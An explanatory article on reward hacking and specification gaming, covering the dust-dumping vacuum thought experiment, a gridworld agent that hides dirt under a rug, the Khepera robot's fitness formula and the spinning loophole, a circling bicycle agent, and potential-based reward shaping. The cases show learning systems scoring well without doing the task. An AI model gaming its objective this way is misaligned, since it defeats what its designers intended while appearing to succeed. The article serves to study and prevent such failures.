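# Proxy objectives and unintended consequences in machine learning: the robot that spins in place

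## What an objective is, and how a stand-in for it can fail

In machine learning, the programmer writes down a way to score a program's behaviour instead of spelling out that behaviour step by step. A training procedure then makes many small changes to the program in search of a better score. The formula for the score, called the *objective function*, takes in what the system did and returns a single number. Training pushes this number as high as it can, or as low as it can when the number counts errors. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, note that "reward function", "cost function" and "loss function" are roughly equivalent terms used in slightly different settings.

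The number used in training is usually a *proxy*, a quantity that a computer can measure. It stands in for the *true objective*, which is what the designers want done, whether or not anyone has written it down. If the proxy ranks some behaviours differently from the true objective, the written objective is *misspecified*, and training can end in *degenerate behaviour*, in which the system scores highly without doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The problem can arise wherever someone reduces a goal to a number, including the goal that a system treat different groups fairly.

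The standard small example is a vacuum-cleaning agent. An *agent* is any program or machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Russell and Norvig (1995) warned in a footnote to their university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, that if success were measured by the amount of dirt cleaned up, some clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a later edition, the machine instead cleans up the dirt, dumps it all back on the floor and cleans it up again, repeating this through an eight-hour shift. This is a thought experiment, but it is small enough to work through completely, and *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a paper on coping with faulty reward functions, still uses it to explain reward hacking.

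### Two routes to the same trick

An *evolutionary algorithm* improves a population of candidate programs over many rounds. In each round it runs every candidate, scores the result with a *fitness function*, and replaces the low scorers with copies of the high scorers that carry random changes, or mutations. Suppose the candidates are short lists of rules for the vacuum cleaner, such as "if this square is dirty, suck; otherwise move on", and fitness is the dust collected in a shift. A mutation may eventually produce the rule "if the floor is clean, empty the bag". A candidate with that rule can collect the same dust again, so it outscores its rivals and leaves more copies. After enough rounds, most of the population has the rule. The process requires no foresight and no representation of why the dust should be collected. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) mentions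 a circuit produced by this kind of search. Its task was to keep time, and it evolved into a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

*Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error. At each time step the agent finds itself in some *state* (where it stands, what lies on the floor, how full the bag is), takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts it towards actions that lead to more reward. What counts is the reward accumulated over time, with later rewards usually weighted less than earlier ones:

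$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $G_t$ is the total reward, or *return*, from time $t$ onwards; $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$; and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, giving up reward now for more reward later becomes worthwhile.

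A toy calculation shows that dumping the dust earns a higher return. Take a floor of four squares with one unit of dust on each. In one time step the machine can either clean a square or tip its whole load back over the floor. It earns one point per unit of dust collected, and the discount rate $\gamma$ is 0.9. A policy that cleans the floor and then stands still earns 1, 1, 1, 1 and then nothing, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.4. A policy that cleans, dumps and starts again earns 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, repeating forever, for a return of about 8.4. Once the floor is clean, standing still earns nothing, while dumping takes one step and makes four more points available, so dumping gives the higher return for any $\gamma$ above zero.

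The textbook chapter fixes the objective by giving one point for each clean square at each time step. On the same toy floor, the policy that cleans and stops now receives 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 and so on, for a return of about 34.4, compared with about 19.9 for the dumping policy. The chapter's general rule is to score what one wants in the environment, not how one thinks the agent should behave. This is good advice, but it leaves the designer to work out what to want. The chapter suggests that the designer might also subtract something for electricity and noise. It also notes that a machine doing a mediocre job all day can have the same average cleanliness as one that alternates hard work with long breaks, and the designer still has to decide which of those is better.

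### Why designers settle for proxies

The repaired score requires someone, or something, to count the clean squares. Russell and Norvig acknowledged in their footnote that how clean the floor is matters more, but weighing the dirt is easier. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot. The designer might like to reward it according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That inspection is impractical for every practice run, so the designer uses a measure that is easier to check, such as whether there is any visible dirt on the floor. A robot with that reward can do well by cleaning, but also by covering the mess with something its camera cannot see through.

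Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning agent that can hide dirt instead of removing it. The agent moves in a grid of 25 cells, with dirt on four of them and a disposal bin on another. It can carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, so covering dirt raises the count as much as removing it. The true objective counts only dirt that reaches the bin. Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor's count, the maximum, and 0 on the true objective. The policy that used the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor's count and 3.6 on the true objective. A learner that receives only the sensor's count gains nothing by using the bin instead of the rug, which takes fewer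 steps.

Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor's count for 500 practice runs. Its final policy scored 23 and delivered nothing to the bin. The lack of deliveries is more informative than the score, because 20 cells look clean before the agent moves. The gain was therefore three cells, although the preprint reports two. Osei made the loophole deliberately and trained on one fixed layout, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism under controlled conditions but does not show how often designers create such loopholes by accident.

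Designers use proxies partly because the true objective can be expensive to measure, and partly because the true reward may come too rarely to learn from. An agent that begins by acting at random in Osei's grid would have to walk to some dirt, pick it up, find the bin and drop the dirt there before it received any reward for disposal. Most random sequences of actions never get that far, and an agent that never sees a reward has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as *reward shaping*. Osei's agent earned a little for moving closer to the dirt and, once it was carrying some, for moving closer to the bin. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they take a particular mathematical form.

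Proxies can still be useful. Rudner and Toner observe that machine learning has advanced fastest where good-enough proxies are easy to find. For example, an image classifier is trained to make as few errors as possible on a set of labelled pictures. This is a proxy for classifying any picture correctly, and it works well for many purposes.

### When the correlation breaks

A designer usually picks a proxy because it has tracked the true objective in the past. When vacuum cleaners keep the dust they collect, for example, more dust in the bag means a cleaner floor. But that correlation comes from observed behaviours, and an optimiser also searches through new ones, including some that increase the dust measurement without making the floor cleaner. This is *Goodhart's law*, the maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues illustrate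 it with a robot rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses, because busy cleaners use more bleach. The robot can earn that reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

How badly the correlation breaks down depends partly on how thoroughly the optimiser searches. A weak learning algorithm may never discover that it can dump dust and collect it again, so its designer may conclude that dust collected is a sound objective. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a reinforcement learning objective is slightly misspecified, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would have stayed closer to it. The fact that a proxy worked with last year's system is therefore only limited evidence that it will work with this year's. Theorists have since formally defined when a proxy can be hacked at all.

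### What reward hacking is not

Many trained systems perform badly without hacking their objective. A vacuum cleaner that bumps into the same wall all day has failed to learn. It leaves the floor dirty, as the dumper may, but it also gets a low score, and more training or a better algorithm might help. Better training would make the dumper's behaviour worse. Amodei and colleagues call an objective function wrong when maximising it leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

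*Goal misgeneralisation* is easier to mistake for reward hacking, because the agent is competent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a failure in which conditions change after training and the agent still acts capably but seems to pursue something other than the reward it trained on, so it earns little reward. Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matches what the designers wanted. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right, which in training had always led to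 the coin.

The two failures need different fixes, and we can tell them apart by how well the agent scores on the written objective. The dumping vacuum cleaner scores high on the objective its designer wrote, so that objective needs to be rewritten. The CoinRun agent scored low on its objective once the coin moved, so rewriting the reward would not have helped. More varied training did help. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

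The boundary is a little less clear than this suggests. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment, so a coin that never moves would itself be a fault in the specification. The narrower usage, which covers only the reward, is more practical here because it distinguishes a bad reward from a good reward combined with a narrow set of levels.

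### Krakovna's catalogue

Much of the evidence for reward hacking comes from collections of cases. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, maintains the best-known one, a public list of systems that met their stated objective in a way the designers had not intended. By April 2020 it held around 60 examples, covering both reinforcement learners and evolutionary algorithms, which she and her colleagues had gathered from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. The list is useful mainly because carelessness is a less convincing explanation for around 60 cases from many different teams than for a single case, where the loophole looks obvious in hindsight and it is natural to think the designer should have closed it.

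The list cannot show the magnitude of the problem, though Krakovna and colleagues say it does. People submit cases because they are surprising or funny, and no one submits a reward function that worked as planned, so the list cannot give the share of training runs that end in reward hacking or show whether that share is rising. Even the list's growth is hard to interpret, since a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post about the list, attributes a batch of new submissions to "the recent attention". Osei makes a related complaint that most of the existing evidence consists of exploits someone noticed after the fact.

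The list is also likely to miss many slow and subtle failures, because it depends on somebody noticing something odd. Rudner and Toner worry more about these failures, which tests do not reveal, than about the simplest specification failures, such as a simulated robot exploiting a bug in its simulator. They note that the simplest failures usually become obvious well before anyone deploys the system.

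## The wheeled robot that could score by spinning in place

Designers can sometimes see a loophole before any system exploits it. Floreano and Mondada used an evolutionary algorithm to train Khepera, a miniature two-wheeled robot, to drive. In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (1994), they scored the robot with a formula that gave almost nothing for spinning in place. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), they dropped the part of the formula that discouraged spinning. They noted that a spinning robot could now score reasonably well, and they changed the robot's surroundings so that driving would score higher.

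### A robot that scores itself

Khepera is a disc-shaped robot 55 mm across and 30 mm high that weighs 70 grams. Each wheel has its own motor and can turn either way, so the robot can drive forwards or backwards, follow a curve, or spin in place by running its wheels in opposite directions. Six infrared sensors at the front and two at the back detect objects within about 4 or 5 cm. For the 1994 experiment, Floreano and Mondada put the robot in a closed loop of corridor 8 to 12 cm wide. The loop measured about 80 by 50 cm overall.

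A small neural network converted the eight sensor readings into two wheel speeds. The evolutionary algorithm varied a list of 20 numbers that set the network's connection strengths. It began with 80 random lists, and a single physical robot tried each in turn for 80 steps of 300 milliseconds. Between trials the wheels ran at random speeds for five seconds, so that one controller would not start where the last one stopped. The algorithm made the next 80 lists mostly by copying the high scorers, mutating the copies and swapping segments between some of them. Each generation took about 39 minutes, so 100 generations took about 65 hours.

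Evolving the controllers on a real robot was slow, but it meant that no controller could succeed by exploiting a bug in a simulator. It also made the robot harder to score. A simulation has a record of where the robot is at every moment, whereas on a laboratory bench someone has to measure it. Floreano and Mondada wanted a robot that explored its surroundings without hitting anything. They also wanted it to be able to learn in any environment without an outside observer, so they built the score only from quantities that the robot could measure on itself. The amount of ground explored was not one of them. The score they used was

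$$\Phi = V\,\bigl(1-\sqrt{\Delta v}\bigr)\,(1-i)$$

Here $V$ is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, ignoring direction. $\Delta v$ is the difference between the two wheel speeds, taking direction into account, so it is largest when the wheels run at full speed in opposite directions. $i$ is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, which is close to 0 when nothing is near and rises towards 1 as the robot approaches an obstacle. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. The workstation that ran the evolution calculated $\Phi$ at every step and averaged it over the robot's 80 steps.

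Each factor closes a different loophole. Without $V$, the best policy would be to stand still in an open spot. Without $1-i$, a robot could score well by pushing against a wall with both wheels turning, because $V$ measures wheel rotation, not the robot's movement. Without the middle factor, a robot could score well by spinning in place away from the walls, since its wheels would turn fast and its sensor readings would stay low.

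### Why the factors are multiplied

The table compares the scores of five behaviours under the full formula, under a version without the straightness factor, and under a version that adds the three factors instead of multiplying them. Each wheel speed ranges from −1 (full speed backwards) to 1 (full speed forwards). $V$ is the mean of the two speeds with their signs ignored, and $\Delta v$ is half the absolute difference between the signed speeds.

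| Behaviour | Wheel speeds | $i$ | $V(1-i)$ | Full product | Sum of the three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning far from walls | 1, −1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Driving down a corridor | 1, 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Standing still far from walls | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Driving slowly, close to a wall | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| Following a gentle curve far from walls | 1, 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 2.6 |

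Under $V(1-i)$, the spinning robot scores 1.0, while the robot that drives down the corridor scores 0.7 because the walls are always within range of its sensors. Restoring the straightness factor lowers the spinning robot's score to 0 and leaves the driving robot's score at 0.7.

Adding the factors would also put the good driver first, with 2.7 out of 3. But the spinner and the motionless robot would each get 2 despite doing nothing useful, because in a sum, high values on two factors can make up for a zero on the third. This matters most at the start of training, when no good drivers exist. A clumsy robot that creeps along beside a wall gets 1.5 from the sum, so selection would favour the motionless robot, and the population could lose the controllers from which better drivers might develop. With the product, the clumsy robot gets 0.06 and the motionless one gets 0, because one of its factors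 is zero.

The straightness factor also lowers the score of robots that turn for good reasons. A robot following a gentle curve, with one wheel at full speed and the other at 0.8, has a $\Delta v$ of only 0.1. The square root of 0.1 is about 0.32, so the robot loses about a third of its score. Without the square root, it would lose a tenth. The root makes the penalty rise fastest when the difference between the wheel speeds is small, so the factor strongly favours driving straight. In a corridor with corners, every robot loses some of its score this way on each lap.

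A robot can still score by spinning despite the factor. In this illustration, a robot that spins with its wheels at four-ninths of full speed scores about 0.15, the most any spinner can get. That is well below the driver's 0.7 but more than a very poor driver gets.

The full formula has another loophole, which Floreano and Mondada do not discuss. $V$ ignores which way the wheels turn, and $\Delta v$ is zero whenever both turn the same way at the same speed. A robot that drove back and forth along one straight stretch of corridor would therefore score about as well as one that completed laps, apart from a brief loss at each reversal. Wheel speed and straightness do not measure exploration. The formula worked because, in that corridor and with that small network, the controllers that scored well also happened to travel around the corridor.

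### What evolved in the corridor

By about the 50th generation, the best controllers drove the robot smoothly round the whole loop without bumping into the walls or turning back, and Floreano and Mondada obtained the same result in many runs. These controllers also worked with new objects, in different lighting and on other Khepera robots whose sensors responded slightly differently. They outperformed a standard hand-designed controller, the Braitenberg vehicle, which speeds up or slows down each wheel according to what the sensors detect. A Braitenberg vehicle gets stuck when matching sensors on the left and right are equally active, because the two responses cancel out. The evolved network avoided this because its feedback connections made its response depend on what the robot had just been doing.

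Robots that rotated in place appeared in this experiment only as failures. In the first few generations, the best controllers crept straight ahead at about 2 mm per second, and most of the others just rotated. Khepera's top speed is 80 mm per second, so $V$ for the creeping robots was about 0.025, and their total score could not be higher than that. The rotating robots scored even less, presumably in part because the narrow corridor gave them little open space to spin in. Their networks were nearly random, and selection soon removed them. This was the opposite of reward hacking, since the written objective ranked the useless behaviour near the bottom.

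Selection also determined the robots' direction and speed. The formula gives the same score for driving in either direction, but in every run the robots came to drive with the six-sensor side in front. Those that drove the other way tended to get stuck in corners that their two rear sensors could not detect. Although the formula rewards speed, the best robots never went faster than 48 mm per second, even when the researchers continued to the 200th generation. The network updated the motors only once every 300 milliseconds, and at full speed the robot would have covered 24 mm between updates. In the narrowest passages, a robot in the middle of the corridor had only about 12 mm of clearance on each side.

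Nobody had written a rule for which end of the robot should be its front or how fast it should cruise. The same kind of search that finds loopholes in a score also found these solutions. They were useful because crashing into walls lowered the score and was also something the researchers wanted to avoid.

### Taking the straightness factor out

Floreano and Mondada saw the detailed formula as a weakness. In their view, a designer who specifies speed, straightness and distance from walls has largely dictated the behaviour, so the robot is hardly autonomous. They also noted that specifying even a simple task takes effort and trial runs, because the designer cannot list in advance every action the robot should take. They wanted to know whether more complex behaviour would emerge from a simpler score if the robot's environment contained more for it to respond to.

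They therefore cut the score at each step to $V(1-i)$. They note that a robot could now do reasonably well by "simply spinning in a place far from the walls", and later mention circling at top speed in the middle of the arena as another possible strategy. The corridor had left little room for such behaviour, but the new arena was an open rectangle of 40 by 45 cm.

A simulated battery was the change that worked against spinning. The researchers painted a black patch with a radius of about 8 cm in one corner of the floor to represent a charger, and put a small tower of lamps above it as a landmark. A full battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and driving over the patch refilled it instantly. The trial ended when the battery ran out. The researchers simulated the battery and charger because the real battery took 40 minutes to run down and another 30 to charge, which would have stretched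 the experiment from ten days to about six years.

The scoring made recharging worthwhile. A trial could last at most 150 steps, and the workstation divided the robot's total score by 150 however long it had actually lasted. Steps on the charger earned nothing. A robot that spins perfectly earns 1.0 per step for 50 steps and then runs out of power, so it scores 50/150, or 0.33. Another robot might average only 0.5 per step because it often passes near walls, but if it recharges in time and spends 140 steps off the charger, it scores 70/150, or 0.47.

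The result depends on dividing each total by 150. If the researchers had divided by the number of steps the robot survived, the perfect spinner would have scored 1.0 and living longer would have brought no advantage. The rule about the charger closes another loophole, since a robot that could earn points there might have spun on the patch with a battery that never ran down. This rule may not have been essential in practice, because Floreano and Mondada later observed that the patch was so small and close to two walls that the formula gave values very close to 0 there anyway.

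Even these rules did not remove the advantage of spinning between charges. The battery ruled out only spinning from start to finish. At full speed, the charger was about three seconds' drive from the centre, or seven or eight steps. A robot that spun in the centre for 40 steps, drove to the charger, returned and spun again could have scored higher than one that drove around all the time and kept meeting walls. No robot evolved this strategy, perhaps because of the order in which the skills had to appear. A robot that drives around will sometimes cross the charger by accident and live longer, so selection can improve on that behaviour. A robot that spins in the centre never reaches the charger, and its descendants would have to evolve the entire round trip before they gained anything from it.

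### What evolved in the arena

The new robot had extra sensors for ambient light, floor brightness and battery level, and its network needed 102 numbers instead of 20. The population grew to 100. Over 240 generations, the average and best scores rose steadily. In roughly the last 90 generations, the best robots lived longer and spent less time on the charger, which the scoring rules rewarded.

Floreano and Mondada then examined the best robot of the last generation. It crossed the arena at nearly full speed in slightly curved lines, turned sharply when it reached a wall, and usually made three or four such turns before heading for the charger. It arrived with about a tenth of its battery left, enough for roughly five more steps, and drove off almost at once. To check that the battery level was controlling this behaviour, the researchers started the robot from four places at equal distances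 from the charger. It avoided the charger when its battery was full but went straight there when it had only enough power for six steps. One unit inside the network became more active as the battery ran low, and its activity also varied with the robot's position, which the researchers interpreted as a kind of map.

The robot missed the charger from a few starting positions, usually by a few millimetres and at worst by 3 cm.

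The robot did circle in one test, when the researchers switched off the lamps. It drove around as usual until its battery was low, then circled in the middle of the arena for its last 18 steps. Floreano and Mondada interpreted this as a probable search for the light that marked the charger, which the robot could not see. Although the path alone resembles the predicted exploit, the timing supports their interpretation, since a robot circling for points would have had no reason to wait until its battery was nearly empty.

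Neither paper reports a trained robot that earned a high score by spinning. The robots that rotated in the 1994 paper were early failures with very low scores, and the high-scoring spinner in the 1996 paper is a possibility the researchers described before giving their results. The Khepera work is good evidence that a sensible-looking formula can rank spinning above driving. It does not show how often an optimiser would find that solution if nothing prevented it, because the researchers never tested $V(1-i)$ in the open arena without the battery.

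### Changing the environment instead of the objective

Floreano and Mondada presented the battery experiment as an alternative to writing better formulas. A designer can leave the score vague and let the environment determine what the robot must do to earn it. The robot had to find the charger, return on time and drive efficiently, though $V(1-i)$ included none of these. This approach has an advantage when the desired behaviour is complicated. Rewarding each part of the recharging trip separately would have required several more proxies, each with possible loopholes.

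The researchers may not have left the objective alone. Selection acted on each robot's final score, which depended on the battery's capacity, the limit of 150 steps, the fixed divisor and the rule about the charger. They simplified the formula for a single step but made the rules for adding up the steps more elaborate. They still had to anticipate what a robot might do under those rules. For example, the limit of 150 steps was partly meant to end the trials of robots that stayed on the charger.

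That problem becomes more serious in an extension the researchers suggested, which was to abolish the fitness function and let the longest-lived robots reproduce. Survival is also a proxy, and a robot in the same arena could maximise it by driving onto the charger and stopping, since it would then live as long as the rules allowed. No other robot could outlive it, so selection by lifespan would not favour movement.

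The approach was also fragile. Repeat runs from different random starting networks reached a comparable standard in only 150 generations. But when Floreano and Mondada placed small round obstacles in the arena from the beginning, the robots did not learn to reach the charger regularly. They then tried adding the obstacles only after the robots had learned to find the charger. After almost 1,000 hours, the best robots could reach it from only a very few starting positions. The researchers said this raised a serious question about harsher environments, and suggested letting each robot learn during its lifetime as well as evolve.

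Changes to the environment did not always cause such trouble. Floreano reported in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* that populations that had already evolved the recharging behaviour adapted very rapidly to important changes in their surroundings. The obstacles may have been harder to adapt to because they interfered with finding the charger. When robots rarely reach it, selection has few successful trips to build on, and the simple score does not reward getting closer.

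### A circling car and a robot that went backwards

Other systems are reported to have behaved as Floreano and Mondada anticipated. In one frequently repeated story, a simulated car that was rewarded for speed learned to drive in circles. One would expect this behaviour from such a reward, which has the same flaw as $V(1-i)$: circling at high speed counts as much as travelling somewhere at high speed. However, the story circulates as a brief anecdote, without the details of the reward or training needed to check it, so it deserves much less weight than the Khepera experiments.

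A better-documented system was a robot built from a Lego Mindstorms kit. *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) examined whether the kits were suitable for students. The robot ran a reinforcement learning algorithm called Sarsa, which keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state and updates it after every step. Vamplew tried it on two tasks, with different results.

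Later accounts of this work describe a path-following robot that earned reward for staying on a marked path. Its actions were to go forward, turn left and turn right. It learned to drive along the first, straight part of the path, zigzag slowly backwards and drive along it again, so it kept collecting reward without following the bends. Because the robot had no action for reversing, it had seemed safe to assume that staying on the path would mean moving along it, but the robot could edge backwards by alternating two combinations of movements. The full Khepera formula would also have allowed similar shuttling.

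Rewarding the robot for its position along the path would have been a more direct fix, but its sensors were too limited to measure that. The designer instead added a reward for the action of moving forward. This goes against Russell and Norvig's advice to score results instead of behaviour, but that advice assumes that the agent or its designer can measure the result. The straightness factor in Khepera's formula was a similar compromise, since neither robot could measure its progress and both designs rewarded a way of moving that usually accompanied it.

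## The bicycle and the boat that went in circles

An agent that is rewarded for making progress but not penalized for losing it can go back and earn the same reward again, just as the vacuum cleaner could empty its bag and collect the dust a second time. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, with a simulated bicycle that was supposed to ride to a distant goal.

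### Learning to stay upright

Before the agent could ride anywhere, it had to learn to balance. Randløv (1998) explained this step for a Danish physics magazine in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each time step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the handlebars' angle and turning speed. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars. It could also shift its weight to one side, as a cyclist does on a bend.

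The only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. This makes learning slow, because the penalty arrives late and does not identify the mistake. The agent may turn the handlebars slightly left, then right, then left again before falling, and any of those turns could have been the cause. The algorithm, a version of Sarsa, therefore kept a fading record of recent choices and assigned most of the blame to the latest ones. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. Across 40 agents, an agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds, at which point training stopped.

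A penalty for falling gives the agent no reason to ride in any particular direction. For the second task, Randløv and Alstrøm placed a goal 1,000 m from the start. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) recounts that they used two neural networks, one to keep the balance and the other to steer. At 10 km/h, an agent would have to ride in roughly the right direction for six minutes to reach the goal even once. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore turned to reward shaping, an idea that reinforcement learning researchers took from behavioural psychology.

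In the first bicycle experiments, the agent received a reward for heading towards the goal and no penalty for heading away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The corrected reward also penalized the agent for heading away from the goal.

### Why a circle paid, and why it was easy to ride

According to Randløv and Alstrøm, the bicycle went in circles because the reward function rewarded circling and because circles of a certain size are very stable on a bicycle.

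Suppose that the agent gets one point for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing when it moves away. If it rides in a circle of radius $r$ and the goal is far away, it approaches the goal for about half of each lap, getting closer by the circle's width, $2r$. The whole lap is $2\pi r$ metres long, so the agent earns $1/\pi$, or about 0.32 points, per metre ridden. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns a full point per metre, for a total of 1,000 points. If the ride ends there and later rewards count as much as early ones, circling earns more after about 3.1 km, whatever the size of the circle.

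Discounting favors riding straight, because the bicycle that goes straight collects its points sooner. On the same assumptions, circling gives the higher return only if a reward six minutes away still counts for more than about 68% of a reward now. Rewards that distant rarely carry so much weight for a learner that makes many decisions per second. The best policy under the faulty reward may therefore have been to ride straight to the goal, which would mean that the circles were partly a failure of learning. The physical explanation deserves as much attention as the bad objective, which is usually the only cause people give.

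A bicycle that leans without turning falls over. In a steady turn, according to the Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding*, the torque from the centrifugal force cancels the torque from the lean, so the bicycle can hold its angle. Wertheim (2007), in *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*, gives the radius of the turn as

$$R = \frac{v^2}{g \sin A}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $A$ is the lean from the vertical. At 10 km/h, a circle of radius 20 m needs a lean of just over 2 degrees, and a circle of radius 50 m needs a lean of just under 1 degree. An agent that had learned to balance but still leaned very slightly to one side would therefore ride in circles of about this size. To go straight, it would have to remove the last degree of lean and keep removing it.

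Randløv gave the simulated bicycle a vertical front fork, which simplified the equations but made the task harder for the agent. *The self-stabilising dynamics of bicycles* (2010) notes that a bicycle with a vertical steering column has no intrinsic stability and is very difficult to control, so "stable" here cannot mean that the bicycle would have kept circling without help. The agent had to correct its balance constantly on any route, but a curve left it more room for error than a straight line.

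Other work also suggests that going straight was the hard part. In *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, Cook complains that a reinforcement learning approach had needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line. Cook's own two-neuron controller can ride towards a goal or along a chosen path. A simple controller is therefore enough, but a learner that starts with no knowledge of bicycles may take a long time to find one. The first reward made this worse because it kept rewarding the agent while it circled, which reduced the pressure to improve.

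### The footballer that vibrated

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) discussed the bicycle in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, along with a simulated footballer that David Andre and Astro Teller had trained and told them about. Possession matters in football, so Andre and Teller rewarded the player each time it touched the ball. The player learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as it could.

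The football example is a second-hand account without training details, so it is weaker evidence than the bicycle, but it doesn't have the complication of balance. Nothing about football makes vibrating easier than dribbling, and the reward alone explains the behaviour. Each touch earns the same bonus whether or not it leads to a goal, and a player can touch the ball far more often by vibrating.

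The bicycle and footballer agents both learned to exploit a *positive-reward loop*, a sequence of states that an agent can repeat indefinitely for a net gain each time. The robot spinning in place was an extreme case because it did not have to go anywhere between rewards. Making the bonus smaller does not reliably solve the problem, since a small bonus collected thousands of times can still add up to more than a large reward collected once, unless discounting shrinks the later bonuses enough.

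### A bonus that cancels around every loop

Ng and colleagues found a form of bonus that cannot create such a loop. The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. For the bicycle, this could be the distance to the goal with a minus sign in front. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward, the bonus

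$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount rate that the learner applies to future rewards. Moving to a more promising state generally earns something, and moving back generally costs something. The theorem states that adding this bonus never changes which policy is best, whatever numbers the designer chooses for $\Phi$.

The proof takes a few lines. Let the agent pass through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and collect ordinary rewards with a return of $G$. The return with the bonus, $G'$, is

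$$G' = G + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr)$$

Written out, the sum begins

$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) + \dots$$

Each potential after $\Phi(s_0)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the last uncancelled term shrinks to zero, which leaves

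$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot change the state it starts in, so the bonus adds the same constant to the return of every policy and doesn't change which policy has the highest return. This is still true when outcomes are random, because if the equation holds for every possible sequence of states, it also holds for the average over them.

If an episode ends after $T$ steps, a term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is left over, and its size depends on where and when the agent stopped. The designer can remove this term by giving every final state a potential of zero.

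### A loop of four states

A simple model of the bicycle's circle has four positions, A, B, C and D, at distances of 3, 2, 1 and 2 from the goal. The agent starts at A. It can keep riding from A to B to C to D and back to A, or leave the loop at C and reach the goal in one more step. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal, which ends the ride. The original task gives no other points, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

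A bonus of 1 point for each step towards the goal, with no penalty for retreating, reproduces the original mistake. Each lap gives rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0, and repeating it forever gives a return of (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9⁴), or about 5.5. Riding to the goal gives rewards of 1, 1 and 2 (the last bonus and the goal reward together), for a return of about 3.5, so the agent does better by circling forever.

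If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, A, B, C and D have potentials of −3, −2, −1 and −2, and the goal has 0. Moving from A to B then earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3, or 1.2. The remaining steps of the lap earn 1.1, −0.8 and −0.7, and the step from C to the goal earns 1. The table compares the returns and includes a simpler fix that subtracts 1 point for each step away from the goal.

| Policy | No bonus | Bonus for approaching only | Bonus for approaching, equal charge for retreating | Potential-based bonus |
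|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still at A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Circling forever | 0 | 5.52 | 1.05 | 3.00 |
| Riding to the goal | 0.81 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 3.81 |

The potential-based bonus adds exactly 3 to every policy, so riding to the goal keeps its original lead of 0.81. The agent that circles ends up with a positive total, but it would have earned the same total by standing still.

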